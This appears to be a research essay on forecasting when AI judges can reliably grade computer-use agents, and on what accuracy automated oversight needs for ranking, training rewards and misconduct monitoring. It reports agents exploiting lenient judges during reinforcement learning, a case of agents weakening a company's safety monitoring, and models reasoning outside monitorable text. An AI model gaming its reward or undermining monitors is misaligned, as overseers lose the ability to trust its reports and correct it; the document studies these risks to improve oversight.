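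*AgentHorizon* gives a real example with longer runs. On its easier part, where the median recording has 118 steps, Lù and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of 96.0% for Qwen 3.6 27B, a small open model from April 2026, when it received each recording in one request. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two recalls, and neither can exceed 100%, so both must be at least 92%, which meets the standard of 90% on both sides. But the items were placed in the easier part because three open models, one of them another Qwen, usually judged them correctly. None of the judges tested met the standard on the harder part.

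Most people might not reach 90% accuracy on *OSReward*'s hard subset. Three annotators gave each run a yes-or-no verdict, so every disagreement was two against one. At most two of the three could be right on a disputed run, so the average annotator was right on at most 67% of these runs. The hard subset comes mostly from such runs, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged 69.7% of it correctly. A judge that scored 90% there would be far more accurate than a single trained annotator and close to the accuracy of two senior reviewers discussing the run.

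Other data suggest that single readers miss failures. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), a human annotator looked for the step where each run went wrong and reported no mistake in 7 of 30 failed runs.

### Wrong labels

Senior reviewers corrected 18 of the 373 labels they rechecked for the hard subset, or about 5%. If another 5% in each group are still wrong, a judge whose actual recall was 90% in both groups would score only 86%. It would therefore meet the standard before its score reached 90%, by about two months on the balanced-accuracy line from GPT-5 and seven months on the line from GPT-4o. Label errors of this size shift the date less than the choice of judges or runs does.

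Label errors could matter much more on benchmarks that take their labels from checking programs. Wan and colleagues had people recheck 71 runs on which a judge and a program disagreed, without telling them which verdict came from which. The people sided with the judge more often. Sun and colleagues' *VeriCUA* system accepted 28 OSWorld runs that the program had marked as failures, and they estimate that about 18 of these were really successes. A forecast based on agreement with these programs could therefore level off well below 90% even while the judges kept improving.

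### Checking the lines against later judges

The date given by the full-set projection has passed, and GPT-5.5 scores above 90% at its highest reasoning effort. This only weakly supports the method, because the trend line had just half a percentage point left to rise.

Claude Opus 4.8 came out a month after the last judge on the hard-subset trend lines. For May 2026, the line from GPT-5 implies a balanced accuracy of 68.7% and the line from GPT-4o implies 67.6%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.7%, which is consistent with both lines given a margin of six points.

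By October 2026 the two trend lines had separated, to about 77% and 70%. In *VeriCUA*, which Sun and colleagues published that month, the newest single-call judges were still Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Their own system, running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 69.2%. This was the best published score, and it was near the slower line. However, it is weak evidence about whether judges' improvement had slowed, because the comparison included no models from the second half of the year.

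The results for newer models don't measure success and failure recall on whole runs, and can't be converted into it. *OSWorld-Pro* used GPT-5.6 models to judge single steps and sub-goals. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* had Claude Opus 5.5 look for the failing step, and it gave the same answer as the human annotator on 15 of 30 failed runs. A few hundred dollars' worth of verdicts from current models on *OSReward* would probably improve the forecast more than any refinement of these trend lines.

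### Smooth or sudden

Those who expect steady progress can cite the three judges matched on success recall, which caught 17%, 31% and then 45% of the hard failures. They can also cite Krajewski and colleagues' accurate forecasts for text models, although those forecasts depended on a fixed training recipe.

Forecasts of when models can judge agents reliably could also be far off. METR's time horizons cover more models over more years than any judge benchmark, yet Cotra's forecast of them proved much too low within a month.

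OpenAI's series suggests that gains can come suddenly. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 had balanced accuracies of 53.9%, 53.8% and 53.8% on the hard subset. At the end of 2025, a straight line through those three scores would have implied that judges would never improve. Balanced accuracy then rose by 13 points in four months.

The step in OpenAI's scores more likely reflects a change in strictness than a new ability. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 seem to have been strict enough to reject real successes, and OpenAI's later models seem to have rejected fewer of them. GPT-5-mini had already scored 62.8% in the middle of the flat period, and several cheap models from other developers were above 60% before GPT-5.4 came out. Sampling error could also account for some of the step.

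The evidence for a threshold in a judge's usefulness is stronger. In the kneeling experiment by Rocamonde and colleagues, the robot's success rate jumped even though CLIP's rewards had improved smoothly. By the mirage argument, accuracy on whole runs could jump in a similar way, because it depends on getting every requirement right. Someone who tracked accuracy per requirement would anticipate the rise, but published judge scores rarely include it.

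### Better judges from the same models

Rosset and colleagues credit most of their judge's lead to its design, but their own tests with different models suggest that design and model contributed about equally. If so, a trend based only on model releases misses about half of the progress.

Some of the more recent evidence that better judge design helps is strong. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, Sun and colleagues' *VeriCUA* raised balanced accuracy on the hard subset from 61.6% for a single call to 69.2%, more than half of what OpenAI's models gained in two years. Extra computation alone helped little, at least with Gemini 3 Flash. Running a simple judge ten times raised its accuracy on the hard subset only from 57.4% to 58.5%.

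Lù and colleagues found an even larger effect from the software that gives a judge its tools. With the same prompt and recordings, Qwen 3.6 27B had a balanced accuracy of 71.6% in OpenAI's Codex and 51.2% in OpenHands. A tester who used only OpenHands would have concluded that the model couldn't judge long runs at all.

Training can matter as much as tools. In the other project called *VeriCUA*, Wang and colleagues trained a judge with about 1 billion parameters to choose its own checks. Training raised its average agreement with the checking programs on three benchmarks from 50.5% to 71.6%, compared with 68.1% for GPT-5.4 in the same role without this training.

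The underlying model still matters. GPT-5.4 beat that small judge on OSWorld, by 81.9% to 77.1%. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) cites a method by Cui and colleagues that lets a judge inspect the live machine. The method raised the judge's accuracy on a corrected version of OSWorld from 84.7% to 92.9%. When Wang and colleagues used the same method with a 4-billion-parameter model on their own OSWorld runs, it scored 65.3%. The two sets of runs differed, so the gap is only a rough guide, but a good design evidently needs a model able to use it.

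A stronger model doesn't always help a given design. On *OSReward*'s hard subset, replacing Gemini 3 Flash with Gemini 3.1 Pro lowered balanced accuracy by two to four points for a single call and for two of the structured judges that Sun and colleagues tested. It raised *VeriCUA*'s by one point. All of these changes are within the margin of error, but together they suggest that a forecaster can't estimate the total gain by adding the gain from design to the gain from models.

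Better designs can also make a judge more accurate on some kinds of run but less accurate on others. On the full set, *VeriCUA* with Gemini 3 Flash had a balanced accuracy of 86.3%, two points lower than a single call to the same model. It used about 350,000 tokens per run, roughly ten times the combined total for three simpler judges. On *AgentHorizon*, GPT-5.5 with tools cost about 40 cents per recording.

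The timing of improvements in judge design is hard to predict. Developers release new versions of their models every few months, but a better way to select screenshots may appear at any time and work immediately with every existing model. Extrapolating from single-call scores therefore probably gives too late a date for the best available judge. The size of the error depends on whether the gains from new designs keep adding up, and there are too few published comparisons to tell.

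### Harder runs from better agents

All of the dates above are for a fixed set of runs. Agents' time horizons have been doubling about every four months, so by 2028 the runs that need judging will be much longer than those in *OSReward*, and the failures among them may be harder to detect.

The clearest evidence that stronger models' mistakes are harder to catch comes from text. *Variation in Verification* (2025) had language models check one another's answers in three subject areas. As the models writing the answers got stronger, the checkers accepted more of the correct answers but caught substantially fewer of the wrong ones. Weak models often contradict themselves, which makes their wrong answers easy to reject, while strong models' mistakes are more often flaws in otherwise sound reasoning. *Hard2Verify* (2025) found the same pattern when models checked steps in difficult mathematics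 problems. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all caught errors more easily in Claude Sonnet 4's work than in the work of the other two, which are stronger models.

Balanced accuracy can hide a fall in a judge's failure recall, because its success recall rises at the same time. A forecast based on balanced accuracy may therefore stay on trend even as the judge misses more of the failures that matter.

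The evidence is weaker for computer use. Sun and colleagues broke down their *VeriCUA* results on WebArena by agent. All four judges were least accurate on Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs. But when judging Google's two agents, two judges were more accurate on the stronger one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and two were more accurate on Gemini 3 Flash. The labels came from the checking programs, whose mistakes may not be spread evenly across agents.

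A moderate shift toward harder runs could cancel a year of progress in overall accuracy. Suppose that judges gain another 14 percentage points on hard runs over the next year, as the accuracy trend implies, and stay at 98% on the rest. On a fixed archive with 28% hard runs, overall accuracy would rise from 89.5% to about 93.5%. If better agents pushed the share of hard runs to 52%, overall accuracy would stay at 89.5%.

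## What accuracy automated oversight needs

The projected dates were for a judge that accepts 90% of successful runs and rejects 90% of failed ones. Whether that is good enough depends on what people use the verdicts for. Different mistakes are tolerable when a developer is ranking agents, choosing runs to train on, rewarding an agent during training, or watching working agents for rare misconduct.

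### What one verdict is worth

Claude Opus 4.8 came close to that standard on the full set of *OSReward*, where Sun and colleagues measured a success recall of 91.1% and a failure recall of 88.9%. If a share p of all runs succeed, and s and f are the two recalls, the share of "success" verdicts that are right is

s·p / (s·p + (1 − f)(1 − p)).

The table applies this formula, and the matching one for "fail" verdicts, to different base rates.

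| Runs that truly succeed | "Success" verdicts that are right | "Fail" verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 53% |
| 43% (as in *OSReward*) | 86% | 93% |
| 20% | 67% | 98% |
| 5% | 30% | 99.5% |

The judge is equally good in every row. When only 50 runs in 1,000 succeed, it accepts about 46 of those successes, but also about 105 of the 950 failures. If someone tested the judge on a balanced set and then used it on very hard tasks, most of the runs it accepted would be failures.

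### Ranking agents

Ranking is the most forgiving use, because errors on individual runs partly cancel. An agent with a true success rate p gets a measured rate of

(1 − f) + (s + f − 1)·p.

For Claude Opus 4.8, s + f − 1 is 0.80, so agents that succeed on 40% and 50% of tasks would appear to succeed on 43% and 51%. Their ranking is still correct, and anyone who knows the two recalls can solve for the true success rate, p. But the gap between the agents shrinks from 10 percentage points to 8, so detecting it takes roughly 1.6 times as many runs.

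Success rates measured by a judge reliably rank two agents only if the judge has the same recall on successes and the same recall on failures for both. Suppose it recognises 90% of each agent's successes, but catches 80% of the first agent's failures and 88.9% of the second's. If the first agent succeeds on 40% of tasks and the second on 45%, their measured rates are 48% and 47%, which reverses the ranking.

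Judges of text do treat models unequally in this way. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine judges mark the answers of 39 models to exam questions, without an answer key. They also measured how similar each model was to each judge, using the multiple-choice versions of the same questions:

κₚ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

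Observed agreement is the chance that the two models pick the same option, based on the probabilities they give each option. Expected agreement is the level that independent models with the same accuracies would reach. The formula resembles Cohen's kappa. Models score higher when they choose the same wrong answers.

All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. Part of this is legitimate, since accurate models resemble accurate judges, but similarity and marks still had a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B right on 71% of questions and Llama-3.1-70B right on 67%, even though Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice versions, 51% to 41%. Choosing a judge from outside the set of competing models therefore doesn't guarantee a fair ranking.

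### Choosing runs to train on

A strict judge such as the Universal Verifier is better for choosing training examples, even if its balanced accuracy is lower. On the first test set, it accepted 68% of successful runs and rejected 99% of failed ones. If 5% of runs succeed, 78% of the runs accepted by a judge with those rates are real successes, compared with 30% for a judge with Claude Opus 4.8's rates. However, the 99% is based on few failed runs, and if the judge rejected only 97% of failures, the share of real successes would fall to 54%.

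Precision matters most on tasks where the agent rarely succeeds, and these are often the tasks where a developer most wants new examples. If the developer repeatedly collects runs, filters them and retrains the agent, the agent also starts to adapt to the judge's mistakes.

### Rewarding an agent in training

Reinforcement learning, which uses each verdict as a reward, produces the same adaptation much faster. Random mistakes mainly slow training. If a judge accepts 90% of successes and 10% of every kind of failure, success still earns more on average than any kind of failure. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) corrects the reward for a judge's known error rates, which works as long as the judge is better than chance and its error rates stay the same.

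Consistent mistakes by the judge are more dangerous because training can teach the agent to exploit them. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of an agent's attempts succeed, 85% are ordinary failures, and 5% end in one particular false success, such as an empty file saved under the right name. The judge accepts 90% of the successes, 5% of the ordinary failures and every empty file. It catches about 90% of all failures, so it passes the usual test. But an empty file earns more reward on average than a real success, so training favours it. Once empty files make up 45% of attempts and ordinary failures 10%, the same judge catches only about 17% of failures.

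Wan and colleagues measured this effect with real judges. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B for 75 steps on tasks from three parts of OSWorld. In each run, one judge supplied the reward, while OSWorld's checking programs scored the same attempts without affecting the training. If the agent learns to do the task, the pass rates from the judge and the checking programs should rise together. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

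| Source of reward | Rise in its own pass rate | Rise in the programs' pass rate | Rise the programs did not confirm | Success on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking programs | 16.0 | 16.0 | 0 | 30.2% |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 | 31.6% |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | 25.0 | 25.1% |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 | 25.6% |

A developer watching only CUAJudge's verdicts would have seen the best progress of the four, but five-sixths of that improvement did not appear in the programs' scores. CUAJudge's pass rate was 7.4 points below the programs' before training and 17.7 points above it at the end. A test before training would therefore have shown that CUAJudge was too strict and missed the leniency that emerged later.

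Offline accuracy would not have given much warning either. On two of the three benchmarks Wan and colleagues used, a version of CUAJudge built on GPT-5-mini told successes from failures about as well as SeekJudge, once SeekJudge's threshold was set to match. On the third it was clearly worse.

The programs also make mistakes, so exploitation does not explain all of the unconfirmed rise. In Wan and colleagues' blind recheck of 71 disputed runs, the human verdict matched the judge's on 48. Such mistakes could easily account for SeekJudge's unconfirmed rise of 4.2 points, but probably not for CUAJudge's 25, because agents trained with CUAJudge's reward also did worse on new tasks. This did not happen with a second model, UI-TARS. OS-Themis resisted exploitation but was so strict that the agent learned little from it.

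Agents trained with SeekJudge's reward scored an average of 3.3 points higher on held-out tasks than those trained with the programs' reward, across two models and with a standard error of 1.15. On *AgentRewardBench*, SeekJudge accepts only 79% of successes. The 90% bar therefore isn't strictly necessary for training, and the CUAJudge result suggests it may not be sufficient. Wan and colleagues trained small agents for about a day on episodes of at most 15 steps. A stronger agent trained for longer would have much more opportunity to exploit the judge's errors.

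In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model to reward a simulated robot for fitting a nut onto a peg. The model often reported success as soon as the robot picked up the nut. The robot's reward kept rising, but it never completed the task in five training runs.

A real gain in success rate can also hide a rise in other failures. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI agents for the physical world, cites an experiment by Luo and colleagues in which training on a learned reward model raised a robot's success rate by 10.2 points and its rate of handling the wrong object by 10.9 points. When the robot was trained on the simulator's own success signal instead, wrong-object failures rose by only 1.6 points, which was not statistically significant. A developer who tracked only the success rate would have been satisfied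 with either training signal.

Gumbsch and colleagues reduce such errors by having a second model rewrite the judge's instructions before training, using a few human demonstrations. They score each version by its failure recall plus one-hundredth of its success recall, because accepting a failure teaches the wrong behaviour, which is worse than the slower learning caused by missing a success. On a can-moving task, *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports that the new instructions cut false acceptances from 26.1% to zero on the demonstrations used for tuning, while success recall dropped to 68.8%. The method produces a judge that rejects everything when pushed too far, so the researchers repeat the search from several starting points.

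The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes two other projects. WebRL retrains its judge, a reward model, on runs from the current agent as the agent changes. ZeroGUI accepts a run only if the judge's answers to repeated queries all agree. The survey still lists robustness under sustained optimisation as an open problem.

### Watching for rare misconduct

Base rates are most extreme for monitors of deployed agents. Suppose one run in 1,000 involves misconduct, and a monitor flags 90% of those runs and 10% of the others. In 100,000 runs, it flags 90 of the 100 with misconduct and 9,990 without, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct.

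For half of the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.09%. With the same 90% catch rate, that requires a d′ of about 4.4, compared with 2.56 for the standard used in the projections. Current single-step judges are very far from this. If errors were independent, a judge with the same false-alarm rate as the best one on CUAStepBench would flag at least one step in 99% of flawless 100-step runs.

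The weak monitor can still be useful if a person checks its alarms. At fifteen minutes per run, reading all 100,000 runs would take 25,000 hours. Reading only the flagged runs would take about 2,500 hours and still find 90% of the misconduct. The same monitor would be useless for shutting agents down automatically, since more than 99% of the agents it stopped would have done nothing wrong.

### What a second judge adds

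One remedy is to have a second monitor check each alarm. If two monitors had the error rates above and made independent mistakes, both would flag 81 of the bad runs and only 999 of the harmless ones, so 7.5% of the joint alarms would be correct.

Models' errors are not independent, however. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two text answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. If the two monitors' errors had the same correlation, they would jointly flag about 86 bad runs and 6,000 harmless ones, so only 1.4% of their joint alarms would be right, barely better than one monitor alone.

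Statisticians express this loss as an effective number of judges,

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For the three frontier models, this gives 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4 judges. Three independent judges at 92% accuracy would reach about 98% by majority vote, whereas these three reached 93.3%.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found the same problem in a panel of nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence follows from another. The nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. The best single judge matched or beat the panel on all three datasets.

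Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the truth and deliberately included many items on which people disagree. But Hossain and colleagues found that frontier models' errors stayed just as correlated after adjusting for how hard each item was for weaker models, which fits this explanation less well.

For forecasting, it matters more whether better judges share more of their errors. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same trend. Hossain and colleagues more recently found the same pattern on the same answer-comparison test, where the frontier models' error correlation was 0.36 higher than that of five small open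 models. All of these studies used text, and none identifies the cause. Judges of agent runs also seem to share errors, since a vote of the top three on *OSReward* gained only about a point.

Evidence on mixing developers is less consistent. Hossain and colleagues found nearly the same correlation between frontier models from different companies (0.42) as between Google's own (0.40). In *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels product data, the correlation was 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them. Its 21 judge configurations were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges, but the panel still outperformed every single judge. Adding weak models makes a panel more independent but not necessarily more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier models with five small ones, the effective number of judges rose to 3.8, but the majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared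 with 93.3% for the three frontier models.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites work by Afrin and Shihab showing that when every judge on a panel makes the same error, averaging their scores does not remove it, and it cannot be detected from the scores alone. Finding it requires evidence from outside the panel.

### What organisations do in 2026

METR uses judges to decide which runs people should read. For a time-horizon measurement, it makes six attempts at each task, or about 1,000 runs. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag runs in which the agent may have gamed the scoring, and several people then review each flagged run and settle its score. The runs could in theory finish in a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks. This process works well for false alarms because people review every flagged run, but it can't show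 how many cases of gaming went unflagged.

AI companies run far more agents than METR does and rely more on automated monitors. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic expects monitors that read only a model's outputs and written reasoning to become less effective because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

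Anthropic is therefore developing monitors that inspect a model's internal activity, and it already runs some in production. Lindsey's team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

The judges in *OSReward* also depend heavily on what the agent writes. If the agent wrote down less of its reasoning, they could probably judge whether a file exists almost as accurately, since they can check that on the screen, but they would be worse at judging why the agent deleted it.

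A monitor also has to keep running. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring. Accuracy scores on archived runs don't measure that risk, so the monitor has to run where the agent can't change it.

Outsiders currently have little information about how well automated oversight works. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing figures on how well the company oversees its agents' actions. Anthropic also plans to host evaluators from several outside organisations. They would have access similar to that of its internal risk teams, and would monitor these figures and report incidents.

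### Three rules for handing over review

The simplest rule is that people stop reviewing once a judge reaches a fixed bar, say 90% on both recalls. Anyone can check this rule, and it commits the developer in advance. But the bar doesn't account for the base rate, and a judge that meets it before training may fall below it during training.

An accuracy requirement is also hard to test when misconduct is rare. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor catches at least 90% of misconduct, a tester needs 29 bad runs, and the monitor must catch all of them. If one run in 1,000 is bad, a tester reading runs at random would have to read about 29,000 to find 29 bad ones. Testers can stage misconduct instead, but the result depends on how closely the staged cases resemble real ones.

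Under the second rule, the judge decides the clear cases and people review the uncertain ones. This uses people's time well if the cases the judge marks as uncertain are the ones it is likely to get wrong. Sun and colleagues' *VeriCUA* judge could decline to give a verdict, but according to the checking programs it still gave a wrong one on about 9% of all OSWorld runs, and under this rule nobody would have reviewed those runs.

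Using a second model to find the doubtful cases may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a model built specifically for making decisions. The language models repeated nearly all of the decision model's confident errors, and passing uncertain cases between the two kinds of model helped little. Kohli's panels were wrong on one in eleven of the items they judged unanimously, and sending only split votes to people would have missed all of those errors.

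The third rule is to keep auditing. People label a random sample of new runs at regular intervals, including runs the judge was sure about, and the developer reduces the judge's role if its recalls fall. Only this rule can catch a change like CUAJudge's while it is happening. It also guards against overconfidence from the first test. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a case in which developers tuned a judge's prompt on 15 code directories until it matched human labels 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 repositories, it matched 51.9%.

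An audit of 200 runs estimates accuracy to within about four percentage points. At fifteen minutes per run, it takes about 50 hours, which is little enough time to repeat it every month. The judge's own verdicts can reduce the number of human labels needed, but Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that no correction method can cut the need for true labels by more than half when the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates.

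Audits work less well for rare misconduct, because 200 random runs would usually contain none. Developers therefore also need to test a monitor on staged misconduct, and they must accept more uncertainty about its catch rate than about an ordinary judge's accuracy.

### Relying on judges earlier or later

The argument for relying on judges early is that the realistic alternative to an imperfect judge is often no review at all, because nobody is going to spend 25,000 hours reading 100,000 runs. Human reviewers and checking programs are also imperfect. The independent expert made mistakes on about a fifth of CUAStepBench's hard runs, and SeekJudge's reward did better than the reward from checking programs. Holding a judge to a standard that neither people nor programs meet could leave developers with worse oversight.

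People who would wait before relying on automated judges can point out that an expert who is wrong on a fifth of hard runs makes a limited number of mistakes, while a judge repeats the same mistake across every run it reads. Training can then reinforce the agent behaviour that the judge wrongly rewards. Replacing the judge won't reveal the error if the new judge shares it. The runs in these studies contain mostly honest mistakes, so they provide little evidence about agents that try to mislead a judge.

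How soon developers rely on a judge should depend partly on whether its mistakes can be undone. If a judge ranks two agents wrongly, the developer can keep the recordings and rescore them with a better judge. An agent trained on bad rewards may need expensive retraining. If a monitor misses an agent sending private data to a stranger, improving the monitor later won't undo the leak.
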